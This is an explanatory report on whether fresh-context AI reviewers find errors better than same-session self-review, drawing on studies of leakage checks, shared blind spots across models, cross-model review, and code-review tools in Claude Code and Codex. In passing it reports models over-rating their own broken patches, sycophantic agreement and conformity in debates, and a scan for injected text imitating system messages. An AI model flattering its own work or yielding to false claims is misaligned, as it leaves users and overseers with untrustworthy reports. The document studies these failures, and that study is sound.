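Song's first paper includes an informal case with natural errors. A fresh session reviewed the draft and reported 15 errors, including two serious mismatches between the abstract and the tables. Another fresh session focused on the references and found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. No same-session reviewer checked the draft, so the case doesn't show that fresh sessions were necessary. The published version still claimed incorrectly that the ranking held in all three runs. Fresh reviewers were supposed to be good at finding this kind of contradiction between text and data.

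*ExAnte* makes a more systematic comparison. Liu and colleagues study whether a model can answer as if it were living at an earlier date. In one task, the prompt tells the model to assume that today is 1 September 2022 and asks for the price of Meta's shares a year later. An answer within about 3% of the real price counts as a leak, because the model has probably used what it learned about 2023. The researchers score only prices that the model can recall when the prompt sets no earlier date. These leaks are natural errors, and the researchers can detect them without annotators.

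In a test of self-verification, the model was asked to check its answer for leaks and to answer again if it found one. On share prices, this reduced the leakage rate from about 87% for both models tested to 5.4% for GPT-4o and 26.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Liu and colleagues also compared verification in the same conversation with independent verification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leakage rates in two tests were 21.26% and 16.45% when it checked its answers in the same conversation, and 0.11% and 0.77% with independent verification. GPT-4o's rate rose slightly with independent verification, from 3.41% to 4.12%, although Liu and colleagues call this a drop.

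Claude's result is far larger than any in Song's data, and it concerns real mistakes by the model under test. GPT-4o had little room to improve because checking within the same conversation had already removed nearly all the leaks. The two results are compatible if a new context helps mainly when review in the old one misses many errors, but two models from 2024 aren't enough to establish that.

A low leakage rate also doesn't mean that the answers are good, because a model can remove a leak by replacing an accurate price with a wild guess. In the main experiment on share prices, self-verification increased the average distance between Claude's answers and human analysts' forecasts from 66 to 183, so some of the replacements were probably poor. Checking for leaks is also unusual because the reviewer doesn't have to work out whether the answer is right, as it would when looking for a bug in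 a program. It only has to notice that nobody could have known the answer on the given date.

### Conversations that contain false claims

Some experiments remove the earlier conversation without asking the model to review any particular work. They are less direct evidence, but they include the kind of misleading history that Song's experiment probably lacked.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tests whether models recover after someone has pressed false claims on them. Accuracy returned to its original level in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset when the user retracted the false claim, and in 3 when the model was asked to verify its answer. Removing, shortening, summarising or rebuilding the conversation history was considerably more reliable. Summarising may therefore give some of the benefit of a new session, if the summary leaves out the false claim.

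*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) ended every conversation with the same request that the model answer from its own knowledge and disregard any prior claims. The table shows how many questions three small models answered correctly with no earlier conversation, after a neutral exchange, and after the full history. The model names are the study's abbreviations.

| Model | Questions | No earlier conversation | Neutral exchange | Full history |
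|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS8b | 34 | 32 | 33 | 30 |
| L3b | 46 | 41 | 42 | 16 |
| Q4b | 31 | 29 | 30 | 27 |

The full history badly hurt one model's performance and had little effect on the other two. A neutral exchange harmed none of them, so the content of the earlier conversation seems to matter more than its presence. A new session may therefore help more when the old one contains a mistaken argument than when it contains only a request and an answer. But the models were again answering questions, and a model that can answer a question correctly may still miss an error in a long document.

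Earlier text might also make a model check less, whatever the text contains. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning traces and had the model write them again in different contexts. The model ended its reasoning in 46% of cases with long added input and in 21% without it, and it used fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Even 128 added tokens made it more likely to stop. The experiment didn't measure how many errors a reviewer finds, but if the effect carries over to review, a fresh reviewer given a page of background notes would lose part of the benefit of a fresh session.

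## Which errors does a fresh copy still miss because it is the same model?

A new session removes the conversation but leaves the weights unchanged, so the review will often miss mistakes that come from the weights. When small open models reviewed their own answers about medical images in a fresh context, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. A different model can find errors that a fresh copy misses, but different models also make many of the same mistakes. In some of these cases, running the code or looking up a source is more useful than asking another reviewer.

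### Errors that come from the weights

A fresh copy misses errors caused by a false belief it shares with the original, such as the wrong numbering for Python's `weekday()`. It may also miss errors because the model lacks a skill. If the model can't work out what happens when two users edit a shared list of holidays at the same moment, it can't write code that handles this or see the fault in code that doesn't.

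A fresh copy can also repeat a misreading of the task. If a user asks for the working days "between Monday and Friday", the model may leave out Friday, and a new instance reading the same request may well do the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that several instances can agree only because they interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context, and judged whether the answer was correct. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, averaged over the six models and five datasets. They accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones, so the average would be lower on easier material.

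The researchers also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were, the odds that a model accepted its own errors were 2.32 to 8.53 times the odds that it accepted the others'. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

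A model can miss more of its own errors than of other models' errors even if it doesn't favour its own answers. Its own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while the other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. A new conversation removes neither a model's ignorance nor any preference for its own answers.

In another test, the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. Some of these matches mean little, because a second wrong answer to a yes/no question always matches the first. But the models couldn't see their earlier answers and so can't have been influenced by them, which means the repeated errors must come from the weights, the image or the wording of the question.

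### When agreement is weak evidence

An author and a reviewer have correlated errors if one is more likely to be wrong where the other is wrong. If each gets 80% of a set of yes/no questions right, the value of their agreement depends on how often they both get the same question wrong.

| | Independent errors | Strongly correlated errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 76% | 80% |
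| Only one right | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| They agree | 68% | 92% | 100% |
| Answer is right when they agree | 94% | 83% | 80% |

If the author and a fresh reviewer make independent errors, their agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 94%. If their errors are strongly correlated, they agree far more often, but their agreement raises that chance only to 83%. When a fresh reviewer approves nearly everything, the work could be good, or the reviewer could be making the same mistakes as the author.

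More reviews don't necessarily catch these errors. Brilliant proves a limit for reviewers that share blind spots and have no other information about whether an answer is right. No matter how many of them approve it, their combined verdicts can't provide more information than knowing whether the question falls in a blind spot. He considers a fresh context only a partial remedy.

### A second review by another model

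In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song had three other models review the 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and reviewed in the original experiment. GPT-5.4 was the strongest, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed every piece three times with the user's request and three times without it. With the 360 earlier reviews, this made 900 sessions. Song excluded 14 failed calls and the 30 same-session reviews of uncertain origin.

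The main comparison allows a user two reviews. Each reviewer should have seen only the work, which contains five planted errors.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two fresh reviews by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One fresh review by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The 14-percentage-point difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.006). It also held in every combination of runs, with the mixed pairs finding at least 44.7% of the errors and two Claude reviews finding at most 42.7%.

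The mixed pair may have done better because the models were different, or because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Song tested this by comparing the pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces without a failed session. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), so the comparison does not settle which explanation is right. A weaker second model offered no clear benefit as a single reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, compared with 28.6% for a fresh review by Claude. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

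Reviews by different models overlapped less than reviews by the same one, on the same measure that Song used for the original experiment.

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Part of the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from its low recall. It found 20.0% of the errors and Claude found 27.1%, so the overlap would have been only about 74% even if Claude had found every error Flash did.

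A different model also raises false alarms of its own. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the other models' false alarms came from gaps or habits in their own training. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature mentioned in the work didn't exist. A reviewer trained before a tool's release might make this mistake.

Withholding the user's request changed F1 from 32.3% to 32.1% for GPT-5.4, from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results are weak evidence that weaker reviewers do better without the request, because eight of the 14 failed calls were Flash reviews without it. If failed calls count as reviews that found nothing, the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points, the same as for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test any of these changes for significance.

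Song also looked for the same advantage in published results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in models' answers. One review by the author model and one by Claude 3 Opus found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the author model, and the difference was not significant. The models date from early 2024 and gave only a verdict on each answer, so this is weak evidence against the main result, but it is some reason not to expect a 14-point advantage elsewhere.

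### Hard errors and shared blind spots

A fresh Claude review found 27.1% of the planted errors on average. If every error were equally hard to find and two reviews were independent, both would miss 0.729 × 0.729 = 53.1% of the errors, so together they would find 46.9%.

Some errors are harder to find than others, and this alone lowers the total that two reviews find. Suppose half the errors are easier and half are harder, and a review has a 50% chance of finding each easier one and a 4.2% chance of finding each harder one. The average is still 27.1%. Two reviews would find 75% of the easier errors but only about 8% of the harder ones, or about 42% overall, because the second review mostly finds the easier errors again.

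In general, let *p* be the chance that a review finds a particular error, and let *m* be the average of *p* over all errors. For two independent reviews by the same model:

share found = 1 − (1 − *m*)² − variance of *p*

For two different models, the covariance of their chances of missing an error replaces the variance. A second model is therefore most useful if it tends to catch the errors the first often misses.

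A low total for two Claude reviews doesn't show why *p* varies, because the formula gives the same result whatever the cause. The harder errors might be difficult for any reader, or something in Claude's weights might make only Claude miss them. Another model would help only in the second case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes the largest component of the errors shared by a panel of model judges to item difficulty, because that component closely tracks how many judges got each item wrong. But that count can't distinguish a hard item from one about which the whole panel shares a false belief.

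The same check applies to Song's comparison. In the mixed pair, the Claude review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64, so together they would have found 64% of the errors if they were independent. They found 56.7%, so these two models also tended to find the same errors. Claude's other two runs found only 37 and 29 errors. If the reviews were independent, pairing one of these runs with the run that found 56 would give 53% or 49%, but the observed figure was 42.7%. With independent reviews, the mixed pair would therefore have an advantage of 11 to 15 points, because GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude did in its weaker runs. The observed advantage was 14 points.

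The results by type of work are better evidence of blind spots specific to Claude. On the technical tutorials, all six pairings of another model with a prompt had a higher F1 (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four kinds of Claude review (17.4% to 24.5%). Even Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, so at least some of the errors that Claude missed can't have been hard for every reader. On code, a fresh Claude review did best, at 40.7%. Song didn't test these differences either.

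Repeated review has the same limit when one model reviews another's work. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra check 110 faulty programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All of them passed the tests that the models could see but failed hidden ones. One reading flagged 10.7% of the programs, and eight separate readings together flagged 30.0%. If each reading had independently had a 10.7% chance of flagging each program, eight readings would have flagged about 60%. The share of correct programs flagged at least once also rose, to 16.0%.

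Dong then examined the 57 faulty programs that no auditor from any of three groups of models had flagged. Two model raters agreed that in 44 of them, the task description didn't specify what the program should do in the case it failed. These labels are tentative, and one rater was the agent that ran the research. But if they are right, many of the missed faults were in the instructions, and an auditor could only have guessed what the hidden tests expected.

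### How much different models have in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

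Two models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The reason matters little to a user, since the models still agree on a wrong answer. Models from the same company shared mistakes somewhat more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A strong reviewer from another company may therefore still make the same mistakes.

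Newer tests also show shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), at least two of 48 independently written programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

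Two copies of one model share more of their errors than two different models do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from two different models. If the errors all have the same variance, averaging two answers reduces that variance by only about 5% when they come from the same model and by about 20% when they come from different models. With independent errors, the reduction would be 50%.

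A similar difference appears when models judge answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

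Dong found a large gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in reviewing scientific code that Haiku had written. Each model read every program eight times. With a prompt that focused on the relevant step, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Haiku flagged about 26% and 18%, so it could hardly tell the two apart. Haiku is also the smaller model, so, as in Song's study, it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Terra did better because it is a different model or because it is more capable.

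In a small experiment in August 2026, the blogger clementzach had two similarly priced models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, review their own and each other's Python code. The odds of detecting a bug were about a third lower when the same model wrote and reviewed the code. But reviews rarely turned a broken program into a working one, and the final error rate did not differ measurably.

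### When an outside check helps more than another reader

Running code helps most when the dispute is about what the code does. Python returns 5 for `date(2026, 10, 10).weekday()`, a Saturday, whatever numbering the author and reviewer learned in training. A test that checks for zero working days on that date would expose the faulty `>= 6`.

Someone still has to decide what result the test should expect. A model that has misread the request and thinks Saturdays count as working days may write a test that expects one working day, and the faulty function will pass. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this risk with five models and three sets of programming tasks. Tests written after the model had produced faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone detected 25%. Both figures are low partly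 because the researchers chose faults that few of the reference tests exposed. The difference between them suggests that it makes sense to write tests in a fresh context that contains the request but not the code.

Tests written from the description can also be wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by models and found that 28% required behaviour that the description did not specify. Often only the user can settle what the description leaves open, such as whether Friday counts.

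When a fact is in doubt, a source is a better check than another model. Two models may both credit OpenAI with creating the Model Context Protocol, but Anthropic's announcement would settle the question. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared adding a new source with adding a new model. Small models had to approve or reject actions such as changing a database, sometimes using outdated records. A second check could use another model, another source of data, or both.

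When two different models checked the same source, they jointly approved 62.9% of the unsafe actions. This fell to 22.9% when the second check used an independent source. Across the whole experiment, changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by 11.3. The design favours the new source because the researchers deliberately made the data outdated, which no model could detect from the data alone. The advantage also did not appear in a separate test on financial documents. The result still applies to a fresh reviewer that receives the same outdated manual as the author, since a different model would have the same problem.

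*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models adopt a source's error more often when the error matches an answer they already find plausible. Having a program compare the exact value, or reading the passage oneself, is therefore safer than letting the same model decide whether the source supports its claim.

Formal checking suits work that can be expressed in exact rules. A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows and rejects any invalid step, however convincing it looks. It doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted, so a correct proof can pass even if the model misread the task.

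If no outside check is available, asking the same model a narrower question may help. Jin and colleagues had models attempt a question a second time. When the second answer conflicted with one the model had accepted, they asked a fresh instance about one visible detail that would distinguish the two answers, without showing it either one. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

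Another reader is better than a mechanical check at catching a false result that is recorded consistently. Dong used a program to check whether the numbers in scientific reports matched the results files and logs. It caught all 49 reports in which they didn't match, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in all three places. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases.

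## What happens when the findings of a fresh reviewer go back to the author?

After a reviewer lists its findings, somebody still has to decide which are right and edit the work accordingly. Song calls this the integration phase and allows it to take place in the original session or a new one, but Song's experiments end with the list of findings. In current coding agents, the findings often go straight back to the instance that wrote the code, so that instance decides which ones are right.

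### What coding agents give a reviewer

Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which a model reads files, edits them and runs commands until a task is done. Its `/code-review` command looks for bugs in the latest changes. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the command ran inside the user's conversation before version 2.1.218. By default it now runs as a subagent, an instance with its own context that the main session starts for one task. The findings appear in the author's conversation when the review ends, and the user can ask Claude to fix them.

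According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent receives its own instructions, a task message, the project's standing rules from a file called CLAUDE.md, and a snapshot of the repository's status. It doesn't see the conversation or the files that the author has read. But when Claude delegates a task, it also writes the task message, so an author could tell the reviewer that it has already fixed the Saturday problem and only wants confirmation. That is risky, given how readily Qwen2.5 72B adopted a false claim once Chen and colleagues told it not to verify the source. `/code-review` largely avoids this problem because its instructions come from a prepared file, which Anthropic calls a skill.

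The word "fork" can be misleading. A skill with the setting `context: fork` has no access to the conversation, as Anthropic explains, but the `/fork` command creates an instance that inherits all of it. A review started with `/fork` therefore amounts to in-context self-review. A reviewer also stops being fresh if the user resumes it after the fixes, because it still has its first review in context.

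OpenAI's Codex has a similar command, `/review`. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Code Review Workflows*, describes it as read-only, with findings that appear as a separate turn in the transcript. For teams that run reviews on their own servers, OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* gives a recipe that starts a new run for each pull request (a proposed change to shared code). The reviewer receives the names of the changed files and a diff (a list of added and removed lines) with five lines of surrounding code. It can read the repository but not edit it. The prompt describes the change as "made by another engineer", regardless of who wrote it, and calls for a confidence score with each finding.

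Codex also follows any review guidelines in a team's AGENTS.md file, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. A team could use this file to tell every reviewer that the warehouse system needs a full second between orders.

### Stated reasons and published measurements

Anthropic gives two reasons for reviewing in a new context. In its guide to best practices for Claude Code, it writes that a fresh Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote", and that a reviewer who can't see the reasoning behind a change judges the result on its own terms. The other reason is that a separate context keeps the review from filling up the author's context, and models do worse as their context fills.

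Anthropic doesn't support either reason with a comparison of fresh and same-session reviews. Khullar and colleagues' work supports the claim about bias in cases where the reviewer gives a rating. Song's corrected results don't show that a fresh reviewer finds more errors.

In OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), people judged reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the diff. This is a good reason to give a fresh reviewer tools, but the study did not test whether the reviewer should be fresh, because none of its reviewers had an author's conversation to read.

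The same study includes figures from everyday use, where one underlying model both writes and reviews code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely on its own in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on its own model's code. However, the rates cover only errors that the reviewer reported. In a separate test on known problems, it consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's. Either shared blind spots or harder problems in Codex's code could explain that difference.

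Anthropic's paid review service appears to do much better. Anthropic's own engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, according to a daily.dev summary of the launch announcement. Engineers may ignore some wrong findings without marking them, so the real share could be higher.

### One piece of work and 4.5 findings

In Song's original experiment, a fresh reviewer that saw only the work reported an average of 4.5 findings per piece. Of these, 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors, a precision of about 31%. The other 3.1 may have included real errors that nobody had planted, but suppose all of them were false.

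An author that accepts every finding then makes 1.4 repairs and 3.1 needless changes, and 3.6 errors remain. To see how the author's judgment changes this, let *a* be the share of true findings it accepts and *b* the share of false findings it accepts. Assume that it correctly fixes the error in every true finding it accepts.

| Author | *a* | *b* | Repairs | Needless changes | Share of changes that are repairs | Planted errors left |
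|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 1.4 | 3.1 | 31% | 3.6 |
| Accepts half at random | 50% | 50% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 31% | 4.3 |
| Some judgment | 80% | 30% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 55% | 3.9 |
| Good judgment | 90% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.3 | 80% | 3.7 |

General scepticism doesn't help. An author who rejects half the findings at random makes fewer needless changes, but the share of changes that are repairs stays at 31%. With precision *p*, most of the changes are repairs only if

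*a* / *b* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

When the reviewer's precision is 31%, the author has to accept true findings at more than 2.2 times the rate of false ones to make more repairs than needless changes. The condition for unaided self-correction has the same form, but here a more precise reviewer can lower the required ratio. At a precision of 60%, even an author who accepts every finding makes more repairs than needless changes.

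A needless change doesn't always do damage. If each one has a chance *h* of introducing a new error, an author who accepts every finding adds 3.1 × *h* errors and removes 1.4, so the work ends up with fewer errors as long as *h* is below 45%. Many false findings are fairly harmless. In one of Song's follow-up reviews, a second round on a piece of code added seven findings, and Song counted one as genuine. The others included speculative worries about performance, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

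Acting on unnecessary findings makes the code longer and harder to maintain. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked for gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that fixing them all leads to extra layers, defensive code and tests for cases that can't occur. It advises asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. False findings are dangerous when they concern lines that are correct for a reason the reviewer doesn't know. For example, if the shop opens on Saturdays and a reviewer who doesn't know this reports `>= 6` as a bug, an author who changes it breaks a working function.

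Trębacz and colleagues express the value of showing someone a finding as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If checking a finding takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, a reviewer with 31% precision is worthwhile only if each true finding saves at least 38 minutes on average. At 70% precision, the threshold is 11 minutes. OpenAI therefore accepted a reviewer that finds somewhat fewer errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, partly because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

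### How readily an author gives in

The share of comments that led to a change, 46%, depends on both the reviewer's accuracy and the author's judgment, so it isn't an estimate of the reviewer's precision. It would be 46% if 46% of the comments were right and the author judged every comment correctly, but also if only 31% were right and the author accepted all of those and 22% of the wrong ones. People working with Codex also wrote many of these pull requests, so the figure can't show how a model by itself responds to criticism.

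A better test would give a model a list of true and false findings about its own work, present the same list as coming from the user, another agent or the model itself, and record which findings it accepts. Several other experiments address parts of this question, with conflicting results.

In the arithmetic test by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B usually adopted a false value from its own thoughts, but almost never one from an external source. This suggests that an author would resist a reviewer's false claims better than its own. But the model had already solved these problems and could check the value with one calculation. A reviewer's claim that a tutorial might confuse some readers is much harder to check.

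Debates between models suggest the opposite. Song cites Choi and colleagues (2025), who removed the markers showing models which answers in a debate were their own and which were another agent's. For one model, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the gap between conformity and obstinacy fell from 0.608 to 0.024. If the gap is conformity minus obstinacy, as its name suggests, this model switched to the other agent's answer much more often than it kept its own, mainly because it knew whose answer was whose. Song also cites Sharma and colleagues (2024) for the tendency of models trained on human preferences to agree rather than challenge.

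Wu and colleagues (2025), whom Song cites in the follow-up study, found that a majority view in a debate suppresses independent correction. An author may likewise find it harder to reject a false problem when several reviewers report it, even though reviewers with the same weights can easily share a mistake.

In Reitich's experiment, which is the closest case to an author receiving unneeded advice, the model broke more than three times as many working programs when its context also included material from a second model. That material wasn't a list of findings, so the rate may be different for review findings. The result is still a strong reason not to ask an author to "fix everything the reviewer found".

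How the findings' source is labeled depends on how they reach the author. Findings that a user copies from another window arrive as a user message. In Claude Code, a background subagent's results arrive as a notification that the task is complete. Claude Code also scans these reports for text that imitates system messages, which the reviewer may have picked up from a file or web page. The scan marks such text but doesn't check whether the findings are true.

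### Author, reviewer, third instance or test

One clear advantage of leaving the decision to the author is that its context includes what happened earlier. If a reviewer suggests sending the warehouse orders in parallel, the author's context shows that this has already failed. But that context also contains the reasoning behind the half-second wait, which the author may use to dismiss a correct finding. Khullar and colleagues' results give some grounds for this worry, since models rated their broken patches too generously in the conversation where they wrote them. Anthropic suggests starting a new session with a better prompt after two failed corrections of the same problem.

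Having the author give a reason for every finding it rejects would help the user check the rejections as well as the changes. Claude Code's desktop app does part of this by marking each finding as fixed, skipped or needing no change after Claude has worked through them.

The reviewer can also make the changes itself, as `/code-review` does with the option `--fix`. This avoids the author's defensiveness, but it removes the only participant who knows about the failed attempt with parallel orders. At Song's precision, it would have the same effect as an author who accepts every finding, unless the reviewer dropped its weaker findings before editing. Claude Code's lower effort settings do limit the report to the findings the reviewer is most confident about. When the review runs in the background, the `/rewind` command doesn't undo its edits, so the user has to revert them with the version-control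 program git.

A third instance can check the findings before anyone acts on them. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes the cloud version of the command, in which separate agents reproduce and verify every finding before the author sees it. In OpenCodeReview, a review agent described by Vaughan (2026), a separate instance compares each comment with the diff alone, without the material that the reviewer collected while exploring the repository. This keeps the reviewer's explanation from influencing the checker, but it also means the checker can't confirm a true finding if the evidence is in another file.

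Suppose such a checker passes 80% of true findings and 30% of false ones. Of Song's 4.5 findings, the author would receive 1.1 true and 0.9 false, so even an author who accepted them all would make slightly more repairs than needless changes. If the author then judged the findings as accurately as the checker, and independently of it, it would make 0.9 repairs and 0.3 needless changes. However, each check also loses some true findings, and the independence is doubtful when the reviewer, checker and author all run the same model.

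A test can settle whether a finding is correct without relying on anyone's opinion. If the reviewer reports the Saturday flaw with a test that fails because of it, the author can't reasonably dismiss the finding. If the test passes, the reviewer was wrong about what the code does. Song cites Gou and colleagues (2024) for evidence that tools such as calculators and code execution let models correct themselves in ways that purely verbal feedback doesn't.

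Claude Code can enforce this with a Stop hook, a script that runs a check whenever the model is about to end its turn and blocks it from stopping if the check fails. After eight consecutive blocks, Claude Code lets the turn end anyway. Tests can't show whether a tutorial leaves out something important or whether Saturdays should count at all, so findings like those still need to be judged by someone who knows what the user wants.

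### What the extra steps cost

Song estimates that a fresh review processes about 5,000 tokens, and that a review in the old conversation would process about ten times as many. The difference in price can be smaller, because providers can cache text that a model has already processed. Anthropic notes that an instance created with `/fork` shares the main session's cache, which makes it cheaper than a fresh subagent for tasks that need the same context. A fresh reviewer that explores a repository will also read far more than 5,000 tokens. If the author makes the repairs, it still works in the long conversation, so the saving applies only to the review.

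Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer could catch a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens the author had used to write the code. Giving the reviewer more tokens mostly reduced false alarms and improved its confidence estimates, which may be worthwhile where false findings are the main problem.

Exchanges between reviewer and author quickly increase the number of model calls. Song's question-and-answer procedure needs four calls for each piece of work instead of one.

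For its own services, Anthropic gives prices rather than token counts:

| Review | Who checks the findings first | Typical time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/code-review` | no separate checker described | seconds to a few minutes | part of normal usage |
| `/code-review ultra` | separate agents | 5 to 10 minutes | about $5 to $25 after any free runs |
| Code Review on pull requests | a verification step | 20 minutes on average | $15 to $25 on average |

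A team can have the pull-request service run again after every update to the code. At the average price, reviewing a pull request with ten updates would cost $150 to $250, not including the cost of repairs.
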